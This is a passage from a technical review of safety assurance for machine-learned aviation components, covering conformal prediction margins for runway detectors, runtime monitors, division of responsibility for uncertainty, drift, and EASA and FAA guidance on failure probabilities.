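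The protection levels also depend on how often the network badly misplaces a corner. Nobody has measured this rate, so Bruvik and colleagues assume it is 10⁻⁴ per corner, with independent faults. The probability of two corners failing together would then be about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is negligible compared with the permitted risk of 10⁻⁵. But if one corner fault in ten happened because the network misidentified an entire end of the runway, which moves two corners at once, the probability of a two-corner fault would be 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the permitted risk.

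### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction derives a margin from a trained model's errors on a separate calibration set. It doesn't require normally distributed errors or a network that estimates its own uncertainty.

For example, a team might want the left side of a predicted box to be far enough left to include the runway in 80% of images. It takes nine calibration images and measures how many pixels the runway extends beyond that side. Negative values mean that the box already had room to spare. In order, the results are

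−2, −1, 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 12

The error on a tenth image is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth-smallest of the first nine errors, which is 5 pixels. Moving the left side of every predicted box outwards by 5 pixels therefore achieves the target. In general, for n calibration images and a permitted miss rate α, the margin is the kth-smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

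Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied this method to two runway detectors on LARD images. They divided α equally among the four sides of the box, so that the combined risk stays below α. The margins were either a fixed number of pixels or a fixed proportion of the box size. The target was for 70% of boxes to contain the whole runway:

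| Detector | Type of margin | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average margin per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5 | Proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6 | Fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels |
| YOLOv6 | Proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels |

All four exceeded the target, probably because dividing α among the sides is conservative. The margins matter because the next network loses information it needs if a box cuts off a corner. The original detectors had average precisions of 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100 when judged by overlap alone, but only 0.8 and 1.3 when a box also had to contain the whole runway. Adding the margins raised the scores on this stricter test to between 53 and 57.

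A 70% target is far below what a safety argument would need. With a permitted miss rate of 10⁻⁴, each side could miss only 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ of the time, and the team would need at least 39,999 calibration images for a finite margin. With exactly that number, the margin would equal the largest error in the set.

This guarantee, like those for Daedalean's networks, is an average over all images, so it can hold even if the boxes often cut off distant runways.

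Finally, the data must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering the calibration images and the new image wouldn't change their joint probability. Video frames violate this requirement because frames from the same approach are correlated. A team could instead use the largest error from each approach, but then 1,000 frames from ten approaches would provide only ten calibration values. A change in conditions also violates exchangeability, so margins calculated from daytime images aren't guaranteed to hold at night.

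### What uncertainty estimates can miss

*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) says that most methods that make the network output its own uncertainty are intended for aleatory uncertainty. Ensembles, such as the four networks in Daedalean's extractor, usually approximate epistemic uncertainty. The division isn't strict, since *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* notes that a learned spread also reflects the model's systematic errors, but only those that occur on data like the training images.

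| Source of error | Reported spread | Ensemble disagreement | Conformal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image noise, distance | Captures it for familiar kinds of image | Mostly misses it | Covers it on average |
| Random label errors | Includes them, so it overstates the model's own error | Mostly misses them | Includes them |
| The same bias in all labels | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, because it covers the labelled runway, not the real one |
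| Unfamiliar scenes | Unreliable | Captures them if the networks disagree | Misses them unless the calibration set includes them |

Out-of-distribution detectors look for unfamiliar inputs directly. Dario and colleagues tested one together with two other monitors on LARD images. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of the operational design domain. The out-of-distribution detector was their filter based on image metrics. The last monitor recorded the range of values inside the network during correct detections and rejected images that produced values outside it. The percentages below follow from their results:

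| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of good images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude limits | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The checks on flight limits and image properties caught nearly half of the errors, but they did little better than a monitor that rejected images at random, which would reject equal proportions of errors and good images. Enforcing the flight limits made the remaining detections hardly more reliable, but the limits are still worth enforcing because no one has shown that the system is safe outside them.

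The monitor inside the network was the best of the three on ordinary images, but it caught only 6% of the errors under severe artificial noise. The image-property filter caught all of them by rejecting every image. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

### Can a monitor replace assurance of the model?

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft systems with complex functions, describes how to use a model without fully trusting it. A simpler, trusted monitor checks the system and switches to a safe fallback if the system leaves defined limits. This design is attractive because most of the assurance effort goes into the monitor and the fallback, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Cofer and colleagues demonstrated it in 2020 with an aircraft that used a neural network to taxi automatically.

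EASA and Daedalean object that a monitor may be as hard to assure as the model, and that detecting a failure doesn't restore the lost function. They don't oppose monitoring itself. Cima and colleagues call checking that inputs come from the right distribution "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. The dispute is about how much of the safety argument can depend on a monitor.

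A monitor converts wrong guidance into missing guidance and adds false alarms. This exchange can be worthwhile because missing guidance is allowed more often. In Xwing's notional hazard table, the limit is one approach in 10 million for an erroneous latitude and one in 10,000 for a missed runway. Suppose a detector would give a wrong position on 5 approaches in 100,000, and the monitor fails to catch one in 1,000 of these errors. Wrong positions then reach the aircraft on 5 approaches in 100 million, which is within the limit. The errors that the monitor catches use about half of the limit for missing guidance, which leaves the other half for false alarms. But if the detector were wrong on one approach in 100, even a perfect monitor would leave the aircraft without guidance 100 times as often as allowed.

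A monitor is well justified when the model already works well, the monitor can check a simple condition with independent information, and the aircraft has a safe alternative. Taxiing can meet these conditions because a separate position sensor can detect that the aircraft is leaving the centreline, and the aircraft can stop. A landing aircraft can abandon the approach if it is high enough and has other navigation equipment.

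The objection holds when the monitor has to solve the same problem as the model. A monitor has to find a glider itself to recognise that a traffic detector has missed it. Even a reliable warning may not be enough, since Cima and colleagues rate the loss of traffic detection on an autonomous aircraft as hazardous if another aircraft is on a collision course. Monitors that learn from data also need their own evidence. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify rule-based checks of operating limits, but their other two monitors learned their thresholds from training images.

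The RAIM-style corner test falls between these cases. It is ordinary software that uses surveyed runway coordinates, so conventional assurance applies to it, but it also relies on standard deviations from the network it checks. If these were ten times too large, the sum of squares would shrink by a factor of 100 and almost any fault would pass. The protection level limits this danger because it would also grow tenfold and probably exceed the alert limit. An error that shifts all four corners consistently can pass both checks, so detecting it requires a measurement that doesn't come from the camera, such as a GPS position or an independent attitude reading.

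## Who answers for which uncertainty: the safety argument and the responsibilities outside it

Every safety analysis of a learned component makes assumptions, such as a working camera or an error-free database. Each assumption removes an uncertainty from the component's safety argument, and someone else has to deal with it. Pai's analysis of the No Entry sign detector is a convenient place to start because he writes his assumptions down.

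### Pai's four assumptions

Pai first assumes that the camera works normally, has the right calibration and a stable mount, and captures the scene faithfully. The supplier can show that the camera meets its specification. The aircraft manufacturer has to show that the mount is stable, and the operator's maintenance staff have to keep the lens clean and the camera aligned. Ordinary image noise remains even if they all do their work, and only the network's developers can show that the network tolerates it.

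Pai also assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a No Entry sign. An airport chooses its own signs, but it can't guarantee that no vehicle or reflection will look like a No Entry sign to the network. The developers therefore have to account for this uncertainty as a rate of false detections. His fault tree allows for both missed and false confirmations, but he gives the whole allocation of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign to missed ones. If he gave half to false confirmations, the largest permissible miss probability per image would fall from 0.124 to about 0.111. The chosen limit of 0.1 would still be low enough, but the margin above it would shrink by more than half. The team would then need about 120,000 independent test images, by the same calculation that gave 26,393.

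The third assumption is that data reach the warning system uncorrupted and in the right order. The engineers who integrate the avionics are responsible for this and can use conventional methods such as error-detecting codes and frame counters. They also need to know how the post-processing works. It counts detections regardless of order, so shuffling the 12 frames would do no harm, but a fault that delivered the same image six times would turn one false detection into a confirmed sign.

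Finally, Pai assumes that pre-processing adds nothing harmful to the images. He counts pre-processing as part of the learned component, so responsibility for ensuring this stays within the component but moves from the people who train the network to those who write the surrounding software. He plans to relax the assumption in later work.

### An argument from three properties

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) put pre-processing outside the learned component. They work for General Electric's successor companies, and the FAA published their report, but it is not FAA policy. Their example is a hypothetical system that keeps an aeroplane on the runway centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings feed three separate networks, each of which estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and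 heading. A filter in front of each network rejects images unlike that network's training data. The flight management computer combines the three estimates and steers through the autopilot. Losing this guidance or following wrong guidance is catastrophic, so the system needs development assurance level A.

Their argument uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't suit. A product must have all three properties:

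| Property | Claim | Where data, labels and sensors enter |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written requirements correctly and completely describe what the system should do | Development data suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious samples |
| Correctness | The implementation meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions | Separate qualification data test the trained model and the version on the aircraft's computer |
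| Innocuity | Anything the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable impact | Requirements on the component or on later systems mitigate every known failure condition, including errors caused by unfamiliar noise |

Each claim rests on premises that need their own evidence, and Paul and colleagues leave the choice of evidence to the applicant. Their example shows how demanding the premises are. It uses flight-simulator images of one runway in Washington State. Label noise is hardly a problem because the simulator provides the aircraft's exact position, but images of one runway can't represent an airline's operations. The network's test loss, a combined squared error in offset and heading, was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. An analyst couldn't tell from these figures how often the aircraft would leave the runway without first deciding how large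 an offset is dangerous.

In the innocuity argument, analysts list every failure condition of the component and write a requirement that mitigates each one. Whatever remains in the network should then be harmless, because otherwise it would be on the list. This conclusion holds only if the list is complete, which Paul and colleagues concede is hard to prove for systems that operate in the real world.

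The list includes wrong answers to ordinary images, although developers expect any network to give some. The network can't recognise these errors itself, so the flight management computer has to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Paul and colleagues offer this requirement as a simple example. It protects against unrelated errors, but if two networks give the same wrong position, perhaps because they were trained on the same images, the computer announces nothing. Announcing a failure also only replaces wrong guidance with no guidance, and the hazard assessment rates both as catastrophic, so the aircraft needs another way to stay on the runway as well.

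Other teams do much of the remaining work. The developers of the pre-processing must treat images identically in training, qualification and flight, and they certify their software separately. The argument for the component needs to show only that suitable requirements exist for the flight management computer, and another team verifies that the computer meets them. The boundary between the teams needs care, because a company that used Pai's analysis of the network and the component boundary from Paul and colleagues could easily leave the pre-processing unexamined.

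### Aleatory for one team, epistemic for another

Dalla Corte's master's thesis, *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (2026), assesses a different runway alignment system and divides the work more explicitly. He wrote it at the Politecnico di Torino with Leonardo's helicopter division. The network uses 12 seconds of position, speed, heading and other flight data, rather than images, to predict how far a helicopter on approach will move in the next 10 seconds. Other software converts the prediction into a suggested correction on the pilots' display. Misleading guidance is a major failure condition, and total loss of guidance is a minor one.

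He classifies the sources of uncertainty as follows:

| Source | Type | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Aleatory | Filters and a mathematical model of the noise |
| Data quality | Epistemic | Not a safety responsibility |
| Label noise | Aleatory | Labelling by a group of experts |
| Model capacity | Epistemic | Not a safety responsibility |
| Time correlation | Aleatory | Correlation analysis |

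This follows EASA's guidance, in which the learning assurance process addresses epistemic uncertainty and the safety assessment covers the effects of aleatory uncertainty. Which team does the work therefore depends on a theoretical distinction that isn't stable enough for that purpose. Dalla Corte also lists wind as an aleatory source, but his remedy is to give the network wind measurements, which would reduce the uncertainty. In their joint study, the FAA and Daedalean classified label errors as both aleatory and epistemic. A correlation analysis measures time correlation without reducing it, so someone still has to decide what to do with the result.

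"Not a safety responsibility" also can't mean that the safety argument may ignore the data, as his own performance measure shows. The exceedance rate is

ExR(τ) = (number of errors larger than τ) / (number of samples)

where τ is the largest acceptable error. This turns a regression task into a yes-or-no question, which Pai had left for future work. For a major failure condition, the rate on the test set must be at most 5% minus a margin for generalisation, and at most 7.5% in any condition where the model performs poorly. Dalla Corte treats the rate as an estimate of the failure probability only if the data are complete and representative, the labels are accurate, the operating conditions don't change over time, and τ really separates safe errors from dangerous ones. Other people have to establish the first three, and the safety assessment uses the result.

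The last one is the safety team's responsibility, and his example shows how easily it can go wrong. He derives τ from a navigation standard for approaches, which gives 0.0033 degrees of latitude or longitude. At 45 degrees north, that is about 370 metres north to south and 260 metres east to west. A program that assumed the helicopter would keep its present speed and direction would stay within these limits unless the helicopter accelerated at more than half the acceleration of gravity for the whole 10 seconds. A network could therefore pass the test without predicting turns.

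The limit for difficult conditions has no statistical margin either. In an invented example from the thesis, the worst condition contains 96 samples with an exceedance rate of 4.8%. Five exceedances in 96 independent samples would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 12%, well above the limit. If a condition fails the test, the team must improve the model or exclude the condition from the operational design domain. If they exclude it, the pilot or the monitoring software must handle the uncertainty by keeping the system out of use in that condition.

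### What the argument needs, whoever does the work

Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* organises the argument by what it has to establish, so data and labels come back into it. Their top claim is that, for every input that satisfies the stated assumptions, the model's output meets its safety requirements, apart from an acceptable rate of failures. Five claims support it:

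- The specification defines the inputs well enough, and the requirements on the model are sufficient for safety.
- The training and test data are suitable, and their labels are accurate enough.
- The model's design can meet the requirements, and other parts of the system limit the effect of its known weaknesses.
- Tests show that the trained model meets the requirements.
- Technical and organisational measures deal with problems that appear in service.

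In the safety argument, sensor quality is an assumption about the surrounding system. No separate claim covers time correlation, although Burton and Herd warn that statistical evidence loses much of its value if nobody can justify treating the samples as independent.

They also ask for a separate argument about confidence, covering whether the assumptions are valid, the evidence is trustworthy and the conclusion follows from it. For example, the camera supplier's noise measurements could be accurate but come from a different lens, which would make them evidence about the wrong camera. Their worked example is pedestrian recognition for cars, but this step does not depend on the vehicle.

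This structure is compatible with Dalla Corte's table if the table is read only as a division of labour. The data team can be responsible for the labels while the safety team depends on a statement of how accurate they are. The next table applies this to the five sources of uncertainty.

| Source | Who controls it | Evidence they owe | What the safety argument must still show | If nobody owns it |
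|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Camera supplier, installer and maintenance staff | Noise measurements across the qualified range, and fault rates | The model works on images from across that range | The network first receives images from a hot or ageing camera in service |
| Data quality | Data team, with the operator's flight records | Origin of the data and coverage of the operational design domain | The test conditions match the intended operation | The measured failure rate applies to some other operation |
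| Label noise | Annotators and data team | Label error rate, checked against an independent measurement | Label errors are small compared with the allowed failure rate | A bias in both training and test labels goes unnoticed |
| Model capacity | Model developers | Training and validation errors, and a record of every use of the test set | The failure rate plus its statistical margin is within the limit | A network that has memorised familiar runways passes |
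| Time correlation | System designers | Error correlations from complete recordings | The failure rate per landing or sign is acceptable without assuming independent frames | Repeated errors look like independent confirmation |

Time correlation is the easiest to neglect because no single team creates it. It depends on how slowly the scene changes, which inputs the network handles badly, and how many frames the post-processing combines.

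### Label noise: a data problem or a failure probability?

EASA treats label accuracy as a data-management objective, Dalla Corte makes the safety team responsible for label noise, and Paul and colleagues require development data without incorrect samples. This last requirement is hard to satisfy literally for any large hand-labelled dataset.

Comparing the label error rate with the safety target is a better way to decide who should account for it. Suppose a model is wrong on 4% of test images, and 1% of the yes-or-no labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors. The observed error rate is then 0.04 + 0.01 × (1 − 0.08) ≈ 4.9%. The model still meets a limit of 5%, so the data team can report the label error rate and the safety analysis can accept the slightly pessimistic result. But if the target is one failure in 10,000, the same labels would cause about a hundred times as many apparent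 errors as the target allows. The safety analysis then needs a separate term for label error, or the team needs better labels.

A bias shared by the training and test labels doesn't show up in the test, so the safety team should require the data team to check for it independently before accepting any failure rate.

### Sensor noise: equipment qualification or model testing?

Camera faults count as hardware failures, so the dispute over responsibility concerns only noise within the camera's specification. Qualification can show that a camera works across its permitted temperature range, but not that a network works with the noisier images from a hot sensor. If the network's developers took all their test images with a cool camera, they and the camera's supplier could each have complete evidence for their own work, even though nobody had tested the network on images from a hot camera.

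Pai suggests a solution that goes beyond his own first assumption. He argues that errors on disturbed or abnormal images usually point to a poor description of the operational design domain, in the same way that aviation treats a lack of robustness in ordinary software as a fault in its requirements. He would therefore include such images in the input distribution and split the generalisation error into two parts:

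generalisation error = error from abnormal inputs + error from ordinary unseen inputs

If 2% of images are abnormal and the network misses the sign in half of them, these images add 0.01 to the miss probability, about a twelfth of the 0.124 limit. With this approach, the developers can use the supplier's measurements to test the model across the measured range in realistic proportions. To do so, someone must know how often each level of noise occurs, which depends on where and when the operator flies.

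### Who is responsible for drift?

A network's failure probability can change after entry into service even though the network stays the same. An airline may add night flights, an airport may repaint its markings, or a maintenance shop may install a newer camera. Paul and colleagues list sensor updates and recalibration among the causes of unfamiliar inputs. In their design, the filter would reject those inputs and the network would give no output, so installing a better camera could disable the system.

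The published analyses identify the problem but don't establish who is responsible for it. Pai treats the miss probability as constant only while the input distribution is stable. Dalla Corte assumes that conditions don't change and relies on EASA's continuous safety assessment to cover this assumption, by checking in service that the original guarantees still hold. Burton and Herd call for monitoring the system, recording data, updating it safely and, if necessary, restricting its use or removing it from service.

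Counting failures is a slow way to detect drift. In the earlier example of an airline that flies more at night than its test set assumed, the failure rate rose from 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per approach. With 400 approaches a week, the airline would expect about one failure a year before the change and two or three after it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the share of night approaches would rise from 5% to 25%, or from 20 a week to 100, which anyone recording the operating conditions would see within a week.

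This suggests a practical division in which the operator records the conditions in which it uses the system and reports any change in equipment or routes. The manufacturer has the test data and the model, so it sets limits for those conditions and recalculates the failure rate when they change. The operator can't do this because a flight log doesn't show how often the network fails at night. The regulator approves the limits and can restrict operations if the other two parties fail to act. Aviation already handles many other in-service problems in a similar way.

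### The rules in 2026

EASA's concept paper on machine-learning applications (issue 2, 2024) gives the most detailed official guidance on these questions, but it isn't binding. In March 2026, Dalla Corte still described it as a reference for applicants to use until EASA publishes implementing rules and acceptable means of compliance.

According to his summary, the concept paper requires datasets to be complete and representative, with accurate labels. Applicants should list every source of uncertainty and classify it as aleatory or epistemic, then reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as is practical and assess its effect on the whole system. If the safety assessment is quantitative, the performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of how often each failure mode occurs, with a margin for generalisation. If the design relies on duplicated components, applicants should check that their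 errors are uncorrelated.

According to Dalla Corte, the guidance also doesn't yet allow learned components whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, and it doesn't let a company lower a component's assurance level because other parts of the system provide protection. It would therefore not cover the runway system that Paul and colleagues describe. Pai criticises the concept paper for not explaining how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety objective, or which metrics and values would be acceptable.

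The joint European and American standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to give the industry a common process. Pai, whose work contributed to the effort, reported in 2025 that the committees hadn't yet published it, so he couldn't compare its requirements with his own. Neither Dalla Corte's March 2026 survey of current guidance nor the reference list in the July 2026 report by Paul and colleagues includes it, which suggests but doesn't prove that applicants still couldn't use the standard. Until the text is public, nobody outside the committees can say what it will require on data, labels, uncertainty or failure rates.

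The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in August 2024, is a plan, so applicants can't show compliance with it as they would with a standard. Paul and colleagues cite it for the principle that companies should keep using existing standards wherever these work, and for the comparison between what a network learns from its data and the low-level requirements of ordinary software. If that comparison is right, a wrong label is a kind of requirements error, and checking the data is part of checking the requirements. The FAA-sponsored research is less settled on uncertainty and quantified performance than EASA's guidance. Paul and colleagues list among their open questions how to test whether data are representative and how to give a model a failure probability comparable to that of a conventional sensor.

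### Should a learned component have a failure probability?

Engineers need to know how often a learned component fails before they can combine it with sensors, computers and a pilot in a quantitative fault tree analysis. Pai, whose definition supplies such a figure for a fixed network, expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a numerical objective for learned components. With a number, a team can also work out how much test data it needs and tell when a model isn't good enough.

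The opposing case is that a learned component should be treated like other software, which existing practice gives an assurance level instead of a failure probability. One reason is that nobody knows the component's operating conditions exactly. Burton and Herd point out that a simple test result relies on the assumption that every sample is equally likely, which need not be true in service. They call the difference between the estimated and actual failure rates an assurance gap, and a confidence interval covers only part of it. The rest depends on judgements about whether the samples and assumptions were appropriate.

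Dalla Corte takes an intermediate position. He sets limits as percentages of test samples and doesn't equate them with the hardware ceilings per flight hour. He chose the percentages because he considers them ambitious but achievable, whereas Pai derived his from the safety objective. A limit of 5% may be sensible for a particular advisory system, but the figure alone doesn't show that a major failure will be rare enough.

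He does sketch a conversion to flight hours, and working through it shows how fragile such a number can be. Suppose a network gives five outputs a second, or 18,000 an hour, and 5% of them exceed the tolerance. If one bad output counts as a failure, the system is practically certain to fail within an hour. If it takes eight bad outputs in a row, and errors are independent, the expected number of such runs is

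18,000 × 0.95 × 0.05⁸ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is well below the limit of 10⁻⁵ for a major failure condition. Dalla Corte's approximation gives an even lower value because it counts only separate blocks of eight outputs. But if each bad output has a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, and 5% of outputs are still bad overall, there are about 38 such runs per hour. The exceedance rate is the same in all three cases. Dalla Corte left the conversion out of his main method because it assumes that errors are independent and that engineers correctly judge what counts as a failure.

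The argument by Paul and colleagues contains no failure probability, but it still depends on one because it relies on three networks to catch each other's mistakes. If each network gave a wrong position on 1% of landings and their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong together on about 3 landings in 10,000. The system's safety would then depend on how often those two agreed on the same wrong position. The ceiling for a catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so it isn't enough to say that they would rarely agree.

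The stronger position is that a learned component should have a numerical failure rate, stated with the operating conditions, definition of failure and statistical confidence that give it meaning. Burton and Herd similarly conclude that the argument needs both measured failure rates and qualitative reasons for trusting them. The available tests limit how low a rate a team can support, and as the calculation for Xwing's detector showed, testing alone can't demonstrate the rates required for hazardous or catastrophic conditions. A designer can therefore use a measured failure rate for minor functions and some major ones. For more severe functions, the designer should give the aircraft independent protection, so that the fault tree doesn't rely on a failure rate for the network that nobody can verify by testing.
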